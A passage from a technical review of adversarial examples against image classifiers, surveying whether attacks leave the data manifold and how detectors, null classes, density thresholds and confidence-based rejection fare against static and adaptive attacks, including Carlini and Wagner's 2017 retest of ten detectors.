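The last row of the table comes from a second test of the hypothesis. If attacks work by leaving the manifold, widening it to include the attacked images should stop the attacks. Kindermans and Staats added to the training images random noise with an expected L2 length of 4.8, far more than the attacker's 0.15. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%, so training with noise eliminated about 92% of the standard network's errors under the same attack.

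This is good evidence that most pixel attacks on an accurate network succeed only by leaving the manifold. But the 94.8%, like any figure measured with particular attacks, is only an upper limit on robustness. It also depends on having more correctly labelled data than natural image collections offer. With about 33,000 drawings instead of 66 million, accuracy on clean images was only 89.35%. Noise training also protects networks much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than it did here.

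The experiment also does not test a rejection rule. Kindermans and Staats note that defences based on the off-manifold hypothesis have performed poorly, and they attribute this to the difficulty of learning a good model of the manifold. Their results are consistent with that explanation, because they had the exact manifold and did not need to estimate it.

### Batches and single images

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, gave early evidence that attacked images differ as a group from clean ones. It used a two-sample test, which measures whether two batches of data differ by more than chance would explain. The test reliably distinguished batches with attacked inputs from clean batches once it had between 10 and 100 inputs.

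A classifier has to decide about one image at a time, which can be much harder than telling a batch of attacked images from a batch of clean ones. Suppose some measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 on clean images and 0.5 on attacked ones. With 100 images of each kind, the difference between the two averages will typically be about 3.5 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the groups differ. But a rule that flags individual images and has a 5% false positive rate would catch only about 13% of the attacked ones. A batch test is also of little use against an attacker who submits one altered image among thousands of ordinary ones.

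Detectors have done better on single images than this example suggests, at least against known attacks. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model trained only on clean images. Such a model generates images by removing noise step by step. They ran each image backwards through the model until it became noise, then forwards to an image again. This changed attacked and clean images differently, and they trained a second network to tell the results apart.

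With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector was right 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On ImageNet, it was right 99.1% of the time against PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, it was right only 88.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about one clean image in eight.

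Lorenz and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that attacked images lie off the manifold the diffusion model has learned. Their detector was trained on labelled examples of the attacks it would face, and it performed very poorly on kinds of attack missing from its training. If attacked images were detectable just because they were improbable, the kind of attack should matter much less. The diffusion model may not be essential either. On ImageNet, an earlier detector that looks for traces in the frequencies of images and feature maps was right 97.1% of the time against AutoAttack, slightly better than the 95.8% that Lorenz and colleagues achieved at the same budget.

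So particular attacks leave recognisable traces, and a detector trained on those traces can find them in single images. A density threshold isn't trained on them, so it will reject an attacked image only if the traces happen to lower the density it measures. Lorenz and colleagues did not measure density. They also acknowledge that their detector is not a complete defence, because it is static and an attacker could get around it.

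### Errors that stay on the manifold

The hypothesis would fail as a general account if a well-trained classifier also had adversarial examples on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found such a case in a deliberately simple problem, described in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere each point is on.

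In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere still found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This result follows from the geometry of the sphere whenever the classifier makes any errors. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's position along any fixed direction is close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Errors are as far as possible from the average point when they all lie in a cap around the north pole. Even a cap that contains only one ten-millionth of the sphere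 reaches to within 5.2 standard deviations of the equator, a distance of about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues prove in general that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve.

The probability density is the same everywhere on a sphere, so these adversarial examples are exactly as probable as clean data. Even with a perfect estimate of p(x), any threshold that rejected them would reject everything. A classifier that used the true class-conditional densities would still label them correctly, because an attacked point on the inner sphere has zero density under the outer class. That benefit would come from having the exact densities, not from abstaining.

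It is debatable how closely the spheres resemble photographs. The spheres have a codimension of 1, while images have a codimension in the thousands. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a classifier that makes no errors on the data manifold can still have adversarial examples off it. Gilmer and colleagues also found that enough data could eliminate adversarial examples on the spheres. A simpler network, suited to the task, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When trained on one million, it still had adversarial examples, despite an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰.

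Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold examples in more familiar data. They trained a separate image generator for each class of handwritten characters, clothes and faces, and then changed the generator's internal code instead of the pixels. Because the generator for "8" is supposed to draw only eights, the true label should stay the same. The changes that fooled the classifier were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and Stutz and colleagues treat them as generalization errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar members of a class. These results agree well with Squiggles.

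Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found far more such examples. They rendered about half a million pictures of three-dimensional objects with the camera and lights in random positions. To attack a correctly classified picture, they moved the camera or the lights slightly within the range used for training, so the training process could equally well have produced the new picture. Moving the camera worked for 71% of pictures, with an average change of 1.83% in its position. Changing the lighting worked for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%.

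Two differences explain much of the gap between those figures and the 5% error rate in Squiggles. First, the networks that Madan and colleagues tested were right on only 58% to 82% of new pictures of the objects they had trained on, so a search had many errors to find. Second, a small camera movement can shift every edge in a picture, which may change it by much more than the usual limit on pixel changes allows. The search method may also matter. Madan and colleagues used a search that does not follow the network's gradients, and in low dimensions it finds errors that gradient-based attacks like those used on Squiggles miss.

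Any test of on-manifold attacks on natural photographs has to approximate the manifold. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered the latent code of an image generator, much as Stutz and colleagues had, and compared the resulting attacks with ordinary PGD attacks on pixels. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

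| Data and training | Clean | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude from their experiments that on-manifold attacks succeed more often, but for networks with standard training, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10. The generator attack also has no limit on how much it changes the pixels, and a generator's output may itself be slightly off the true manifold. To compare attacks of equal size, Xiao and colleagues restricted an L2 attack on CIFAR-10 either to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 12% with the first restriction and to 22% with the second.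 Five hundred directions is far more than the roughly 20 dimensions of the manifold, so even the stronger attack probably left it.

The last row of the table matters more for a rejection rule. Adversarial training on pixel attacks gave the network substantial protection against those attacks but little against changes made through the generator. Shamir and colleagues predict something similar. In their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the manifold instead of straight out of it. A density threshold added to such a network would be less able to detect the attacks that still succeed, because they would look more like data.

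### Attacked images that score as more typical than clean ones

Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, report a finding that seems to contradict the hypothesis directly. They used a way of reading a probability density out of an ordinary classifier, which *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had introduced. Before the softmax step, the network computes one unrestricted number per class, the logit. If z_y(x) is the logit for class y, the energy of an image is

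E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(z_y(x)),

and the classifier's implicit density is proportional to exp(−E(x)). Large logits mean low energy and high implicit density.

On CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, images attacked with untargeted PGD had lower energy than clean images, meaning that they were more typical than real photographs under the classifier's implicit model. More attack steps lowered the energy further. Beadini and Masi built a detector that flags images with unusually low energy. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it caught 98.38% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 1.62% of clean ones. They then built an attack that kept the energy at a normal level, which made the detector useless.

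All the images that this detector caught had unusually high probability, so a rule that rejects only improbable inputs would have accepted them.

The implicit density need not match how common an image is, because ordinary training depends only on the posteriors, which don't determine that density. Suppose the largest of ten logits is 10 and the others are 0. The energy is then about −10, and the posterior for the top class is 99.96%. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the posteriors unchanged but multiplies the implicit density by e⁵, or about 148.

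Mirza, Briglia and colleagues make the same reservation in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. By "more likely" they mean more likely under the model, and they accept that attacks limited by a pixel budget move images out of the true data distribution. They also found that the direction of the energy shift depends on the attack. Untargeted PGD lowered the images' energy, a targeted version of a similar attack raised it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produced energies that overlapped almost completely with those of clean images.

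The shift in energy follows from each attack's objective. The usual training loss for true label y is −z_y(x) − E(x). An untargeted attack raises this loss by lowering the true class's logit, the energy, or both. If both fall, the logit of some wrong class must have risen a great deal. A targeted attack lowers the loss for its chosen label, which pushes the energy up instead. The Carlini–Wagner objective depends only on the margin between logits, so it doesn't directly push the energy either way.

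This helps to reconcile Beadini and Masi with *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which assumes the opposite. That paper places adversarial examples in low-density, high-energy regions, near or beyond the edge of the data, and describes adversarial training as pulling them back toward clean images. Which description fits depends on the attack and on the model used to estimate density. If adversarial training does pull attacked images back into dense regions, it also removes the difference in density that a threshold would use to detect them.

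The result is weaker evidence against kernel densities, which Hechtlinger and colleagues used, than against the implicit model's density. A logit can keep growing as features move further in the direction of a class, even past every real member of it, while a kernel density estimate falls toward zero once no training images are nearby. Untargeted PGD might push features that far, and the kernel-density classifier would then return the null set for an image that the implicit model rates as extremely typical. Mirza and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of density.

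### Pixel density and feature density

An image can be far from the manifold in pixel space and still have features typical of the wrong class. For example, suppose a classifier has a single feature, which it computes by multiplying each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized image by +1 or −1 and adding the results. On clean images, this sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 0 for class A and 60 for class B. A forced-label classifier puts the boundary at 30. A density-based classifier with 99% coverage labels an image A if the sum is between −25.8 and 25.8, labels it B if the sum is between 34.2 and 85.8, and otherwise abstains.

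An attacker starts from an A image with a sum of exactly 0 and shifts each number up or down, depending on its weight, by the same small amount. This adds a kind of faint speckle that natural images don't contain.

| Shift, in 255ths | L2 distance from the original | Sum | Forced label | Density-based set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A | {A} |
| 2 | 0.43 | 24.1 | A | {A} |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 30.1 | B | { } |
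| 5 | 1.09 | 60.2 | B | {B} |

The third row shows the result that Hechtlinger and colleagues expected. An attack that stops as soon as the forced label changes leaves the image in the gap between the classes, and the classifier returns the null set. A shift of 5, still within the common budget of 8/255, moves the image twice as far from the original in pixel space and brings its one feature almost exactly to the average for class B. The density rule therefore accepts the image as a typical member of the wrong class. The stronger speckle has moved the image farther from the manifold but into a region of higher feature density.

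The rule gives some protection. A forced label changes at a shift of about 2.5, while the density-based classifier gives no wrong label until about 2.8. At 90% coverage that limit rises to 3.6, but the classifier returns the null set for about 10% of clean images. At 50% coverage the limit rises to 4.4, but half of the clean images get the null set. No threshold that accepts the average member of B can protect this image against a shift of 5. The limit depends on how far the attacker's budget can move the features, and a better estimate of density would not change that.

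Real networks compute many more features, which makes it harder to hit a typical combination of all of them, but they still discard most of the information in the pixels. ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 pixel values and passes 2,048 features to its last layer. Almost any image therefore has at least 148,480 independent directions in which a small enough change leaves every feature the same. Noise in those directions could take an image off the manifold without altering its feature density.

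Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of pixel space a trained network assigns to a class. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. Almost all of the resulting images still looked like noise. By one measure of dimension, they spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class spread over about 10. When a region spreads over nearly every dimension, every photograph is close to it, and a small change is enough to move the photograph into it.

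Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, although the most robust network's region still had a dimension of about 250. This is a correlation, and the region is defined by the posterior, so the result does not show what a threshold on feature density would do. Such a threshold would remove the parts of the region with unusual features but keep the noise images whose features happen to be normal. Judging by the count for ResNet-50, there could be a great many such images.

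Salvatore and colleagues accept that attacked images usually leave the manifold, but they think this happens because these regions are so large. They cite the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues as proof that leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation. They argue that a defence would have to change the size of the regions.

One could instead estimate density from the pixels, where the speckle is visible. That requires a good model of the whole distribution of images for each class, which is much harder to learn than a list of useful features. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly optimal classifier of this kind is not guaranteed to detect attacked inputs. In their experiments, these classifiers were robust on MNIST digits, but their robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10.

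## An extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and the 2017 retest of ten detectors

A network can also learn to abstain without estimating any density. The simplest way is to add one more output, a null class, and include training images that belong to none of the real classes. A network for handwritten digits then has eleven outputs instead of ten, and it abstains whenever the eleventh is the highest. The method needs no threshold, because the network learns to separate digits from other images the same way it learns to tell a 4 from a 9. Choosing training images for the null class is hard, because the class is supposed to contain everything that isn't a digit.

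### Null images for digits

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, first tried the idea on images of three pixels. Each image contains a pair of neighbouring pixels that gets either brighter or darker from left to right, and the network has to decide which. All possible three-pixel images fill a cube, and the genuine ones occupy four small boxes that make up about 0.2% of its volume. An ordinary network divided the whole cube between the two labels, so a small change to a genuine image could often give it the wrong label. When Roos replaced half of the training images with random noise labelled as null, the regions for the two real labels shrank to fit tightly around the boxes.

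Random noise works in three dimensions because it can reach everywhere. Roos's training run included about 15,000 noise images, enough to place about 25 along each edge of the cube. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and a cube with 784 dimensions has about 10²³⁶ corners alone. Grosse and colleagues had already considered training on samples from everywhere outside the real classes and called it "practically infeasible". Roos therefore had to guess which parts of the space mattered, and used three kinds of null image:

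- random noise
- the average of two digits from different classes, which looks like one faint digit on top of another
- a digit cut into square tiles, from 1 to 14 pixels wide, and shuffled.

Roos trained networks on all seven combinations of the three kinds of null image, along with a baseline trained without any, and repeated everything 30 times. Null images made up half of the training set for every network except the baseline. The baseline labelled 99.23% of clean digits correctly, and the null-trained networks slightly fewer, about 99%.

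Roos attacked the baseline network with FGSM, which changes every pixel in a single step, and used the smallest step that made the network mislabel each digit. The most common step size was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than 80% were below 0.4. The null-trained networks mislabeled almost none of the same images if their training had included a good variety of null images. They assigned most of the attacked digits to the null class and labeled a few correctly. Roos plots these shares without giving exact percentages.

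The kind of null image made a large difference. Networks trained on noise alone did only slightly better than the baseline. Training on averaged digits protected well against steps of up to about 0.6, and training on shuffled digits protected well against steps of about 0.5 or more. Networks trained on both made almost no errors at any step size up to 1.

This was a weak attack, however. Roos computed every attacked digit on the baseline network, which never abstained, so the attack was static and also had to transfer to a network with different weights. Roos acknowledges that the method still needs testing against stronger attacks with many steps, and on photographs.

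The best networks also rejected nearly every digit that the attack had changed by more than 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, although people could still read many of them easily. These rejections count as successes under robust accuracy with rejection, because the networks labelled the clean versions correctly. But these networks might also reject a smudged or badly scanned digit, and Roos did not test harmless changes of the same size.

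Roos's explanation for the success also suggests that it may not carry over to photographs. The pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly all black or white, so clean digits lie near the corners of the 784-dimensional cube. FGSM moves them along the faces between corners, where averages of two digits also lie, so both attacked and averaged digits contain a lot of grey. A network could do well on this test by sending images with too much grey to the null class. That cue would not work for photographs, which are full of intermediate values.

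### Training the extra class on attacked images

Grosse and colleagues had trained a similar extra class three years earlier, in the 2017 paper that also introduced their test for batches of images. They trained a network, attacked its training images, and trained a second network with the attacked images as an eleventh class, so they did not have to guess where adversarial examples might lie. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and in their main example the second network wrongly assigned about 0.5% of clean digits to the extra class.

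Unlike Roos, they computed most of their attacks directly on the network with the extra class. The network caught at least 99.8% of FGSM images with a step of 0.2 or more, and 83.8% of images from JSMA, an attack that changes a limited number of pixels. It classified nearly all the remaining JSMA images as the wrong digit.

Those figures come from networks trained and tested on the same kind of attack. A network whose extra class contained only FGSM images caught 9.6% of JSMA images and mislabelled the rest. A network trained on JSMA images did much better on FGSM images, catching 96.6% at a step of 0.275. Roos's null images have an advantage here because they don't depend on any particular attack. But neither set of experiments included a strong attack designed to avoid the extra class.

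### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran that test on Grosse and colleagues' extra class and nine other detectors. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, and so makes a static attack. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and makes an adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and the training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training images.

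Carlini and Wagner set no perturbation budget. They used only targeted attacks and searched for the smallest change that would succeed, so a good detector forces the attacker to make a much larger change. Interpreting a 100% success rate therefore requires the average L2 distance between the original and attacked images.

The extra class detected 98.5% of static attacks on digits. The network labeled about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images was only about 10% greater than for an undefended network (2.26 versus 2.05).

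Hiding the detector's parameters gave little extra protection. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, then trained the attacker's detector on one half and the defender's on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3. Against networks without the extra class, the same procedure had the same success rate at a distance of 5.1. The attacker had to make larger changes because the network was unfamiliar, and the detector increased the size of those changes by only 4%.

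On CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, the extra class failed even against static attacks. To catch 70% of attacked images, it had to flag 40% of clean ones. If 1% of images were attacks, 10,000 images would produce 70 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

The results on digits make sense because the extra class is one more output of a network whose other outputs an attacker can already control with small changes to the pixels. An attacker who can make "9" score higher than "4" can usually make it score higher than "attacked" too. Roos's null class, which came after the retest, is built the same way. Different null images might make it harder to avoid, but Roos's experiments give little reason to expect that.

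The table shows Carlini and Wagner's results for this detector and four others. The last two columns give the average L2 distance of successful attacks.

| Detector | Images | Static attacks detected | Distance without detector | Distance with adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, using pixels | digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network, using inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.17 | 0.23 |
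| Kernel density | digits | effective, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra robustness against adaptive attacks, three gave a little, and two helped substantially only on simple data. Even against static attacks, six did much worse than their inventors had expected, because the original tests used weaker attacks. For example, the detector that used inner layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks.

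Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. This detector runs an image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there, but a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes that fooled it were still too small to see.

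### The kernel-density detector

The detector most like Hechtlinger and colleagues' classifier comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). It compares a new image's features in the network's last hidden layer with those of the training images in the class the network predicted. It uses the same kind of density estimate as Hechtlinger and colleagues, and flags the image if the density is too low.

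Feinman and colleagues assumed that attacked images lie off the data manifold, but they did not expect density to catch them all. An image that has moved into the wrong class's region should be easy to detect if it is still far from that class's real members, but much harder if it is close to them. They added the dropout test to help with the harder cases, particularly near the boundary between two classes.

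They also followed a few digits through an attack. At each step, the density under the original class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around when the label changed. They interpreted this as the digits moving towards the wrong class without reaching it, which a density threshold can catch.

Their own tests used only static attacks, and the results were encouraging. Depending on the attack, 90.5% to 98.5% of attacked digit images had a lower density than the originals, as did 70.1% to 98.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. When they combined density with dropout uncertainty, the detector ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one 92.6% of the time on digits and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing.

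Carlini and Wagner retested the density detector on its own against static attacks, which are made without knowledge of the detector. It caught these attacks on digits but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals, so no threshold that accepted most clean images could have worked.

This seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who found a lower density for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images under an attack with the same name. But they used a version that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and its images were an average distance of 2.70 from the originals. The version in the retest minimizes the L2 distance, which was about 0.2 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The networks also differed. Accuracy on clean images was 82.6% in the original tests and 91.5% in the retest. Neither paper separates the effect of the attack version from that of the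 network. The conflict shows that attacks do not always lower an image's density, which agrees with Beadini and Masi's later finding that some attacks make images look more typical than real photographs.

On digits, the adaptive attack aimed for images with a wrong label and a higher density than half of the training images. The resulting images evaded the detector, but their average distance from the originals rose from 2.05 to 3.81. This helps the defender because people begin to notice changes of that size. Secrecy gave no further protection, since an attacker who had only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, succeeded at the same distance.

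The strictest setting in Hechtlinger and colleagues' attack experiment was 50% coverage, which puts the threshold at about the median for the class, as in Carlini and Wagner's aim. An attacked digit that met that aim would probably pass the threshold, and would pass more easily at 90% coverage.

Feinman and colleagues' detector, however, checks only the class that the network predicted, while Hechtlinger and colleagues' classifier checks every class. A set that keeps the true label still fits the 2019 claim, so to contradict that claim an attacker must raise the input's density under a wrong class and also lower it under the true one. The retest didn't measure whether the density under the true class fell. Its 80% figure therefore suggests that null sets would have been rare on CIFAR-10, but doesn't indicate how many sets would have lost the true label. The digits that Feinman and colleagues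 followed suggest that the two changes often happen together.

The retest also worked at a smaller scale, with ten classes of small images, while Hechtlinger and colleagues had 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. An attacker may find it harder to match typical values for so many features, but also has far more wrong labels to aim for with 1,000 classes. The retest therefore gives strong evidence against relying on low feature density to reveal an attack, and weaker evidence about exactly which sets of labels the 2019 classifier would return.

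### Why digits misled researchers

Kernel density was among the most effective detectors on digits but useless on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it. They also point to earlier work that found similar methods robust on digits. Handwritten digits are simple enough for comparisons with training images to work well.

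MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks make some of these pixels slightly brighter, which also gives detectors an accidental signal. One of the ten detectors, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, looked at the directions in which training images vary, ordered from most to least important. Attacked digits differed from clean ones far more in the least important directions, which seemed to reveal something basic about adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 directions, which mostly involve the border, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images.

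On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border, the detector found no difference between attacked and clean images. Even on digits, attackers who knew about the signal could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. Roos's null images may have benefited from a similar quirk of the digit collection, whose clean images lack grey.

Weak attacks made the problem worse. Grosse and colleagues' batch test had worked on FGSM and JSMA images, but it could not tell 100 attacked digits from clean ones when the retest used a stronger attack, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended testing on more than MNIST, using strong attacks designed to evade the detector, and reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean images. Hechtlinger and colleagues followed the first recommendation by using ImageNet, but their attacks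 were static.

### Retests since 2017

Later defences were tested more carefully, but most were still broken. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported successful attacks on seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still defeated thirteen defences, including several detectors and a generative classifier based on p(x|y). They found that many detectors accept an altered image if its features closely match those of a real image from another class. A threshold on the density of those features would probably accept the altered image too, because it would score about as well as the real one.

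In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, the best combination of AI agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those from real research code. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues still described proposed defences as "rapidly broken by adaptive attacks" or effective only against a narrow set of them. They list adversarial training as an exception that still holds up in tests, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and doesn't protect against kinds of change absent from training.

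## Rejecting predictions of low confidence

Under the most common rejection rule, the classifier returns ⊥ if its highest softmax output, called its confidence, is below a threshold t. This rule needs no density estimate or extra class, and anyone can add it to a trained network because the softmax outputs already exist.

Confidence compares the known classes with one another, while a density threshold compares the input with the members of each class. In the earlier two-class example, a confidence threshold would reject inputs near 2, where the classes overlap, but would accept the input 20, which is far from both. An attacked image passes the confidence threshold whenever one wrong class scores far enough above the others.

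### High confidence far from the data

The two-class example used exact posteriors. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that common networks behave the same way because of how they are built. These networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate.

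The proof follows a straight line outward from the origin.

1. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region, each logit changes steadily with distance, at its own rate.
3. Barring ties, one class has the highest rate. Its lead over the others keeps growing, and the softmax step turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

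Suppose two classes have logits of 2r and 1.5r at distance r. The difference is 0.5r, so the confidence is 99.3% at r = 10 and 99.995% at r = 20.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. To test whether the effect still occurs within this range, they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these images. They also proved that a radial basis function network does not have this problem. Such a network adds up bump-shaped functions centred on training points, much like a kernel density estimate, and gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

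Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on attacked images, which lie close to real photographs, so the theorem doesn't explain why their confidence is high. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on clean images, 82.5% on noise and 100.0% on images attacked with an L∞ budget of 0.1. A threshold that accepted 95% of clean images accepted all the attacked ones. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in about 97% of random pairs.

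Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise and on everything within a small distance of it. Average confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The effect carried over only partly to attacked images, where average confidence fell to 63.3% and a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images still accepted 59% of attacked ones.

### Attacks that aim for a confident mistake

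An ordinary untargeted attack is a poor test of a confidence threshold because it is designed to make the true label improbable, not to make one wrong label probable. Suppose a network with four classes receives two altered versions of a panda photograph, both within the allowed perturbation size. For the first version it gives "panda" 1% and each of the other classes 33%. For the second it gives "panda" 8%, "bus" 90% and the other two 1% each. The usual training loss is 4.6 for the first version and 2.5 for the second, so an attack that maximises this loss will produce the first. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.9 would reject that version but accept the second.

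In 2018, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed a better test in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks against Confidence Thresholding Models*. Their attack, MaxConfidence, tries every wrong class and keeps the permitted image that the classifier misclassifies with the highest confidence.

Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature* that an attacker who looks for the permitted image with the highest wrong-class probability need not know the exact threshold if it is at least ½. At most one class can have a probability above ½, so if any permitted image gets an accepted wrong label, the image with the highest wrong-class probability does too. This can fail when the threshold is below ½. Suppose the correct label is "panda" and the threshold is 0.35. The attacker would choose an image with "bus" at 0.45 and "panda" at 0.50, which is still labelled correctly, over one with "bus" at 0.40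 and "panda" at 0.30, which would be accepted as a bus. Defenders who want few mistakes will usually set the threshold above ½, where keeping it secret gives no protection against an attack on a single image.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot also proposed plotting a curve instead of reporting one accuracy figure. Each point corresponds to a confidence threshold. Its height is the share of clean images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, and its horizontal position is the share of attacked images that it accepts and labels wrongly. A good defence has a curve close to the top left corner. A classifier that rejects everything sits at the bottom left.

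Simple defences did well on this test with MNIST digits and badly with CIFAR images. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot took this as another reason to stop using MNIST to judge robustness. One likely cause of the difference is again that the digits are almost entirely black and white. The usual L∞ budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the halfway point, so a network could undo much of the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white, but the same rounding would ruin a colour photograph.

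### Training a network to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct label throughout the perturbation budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) argued in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that this makes the network fragile just beyond the budget, because nothing in the training lowers its confidence there. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as an image moves towards an attack, in the hope that its confidence will stay low beyond the budget. A confidence threshold then rejects the attacked images.

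Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, the training program looks for the change δ, within an L∞ budget of ε, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The network then learns to output the distribution

ỹ = λ(δ) · (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (equal probability on all K classes),

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.

The power of 10 makes the target fall very quickly. With ten classes, it takes these values.

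| Size of change, as a share of the budget | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the rejection threshold was about 0.6. CCAT's target confidence drops below that once a change uses 6% of the budget. The budget was 0.03, and 6% of it is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. CCAT is therefore designed to reject attacked images, even very slightly altered ones, rather than label them correctly.

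Stutz and colleagues also give a small example in which abstaining avoids a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Two inputs with different labels lie ε apart. Adversarial training requires each label to hold at both points, so at best it always predicts the more common label and gets the other input wrong. CCAT requires confidence only at the clean inputs, so it can get both right.

### Error rates after thresholding

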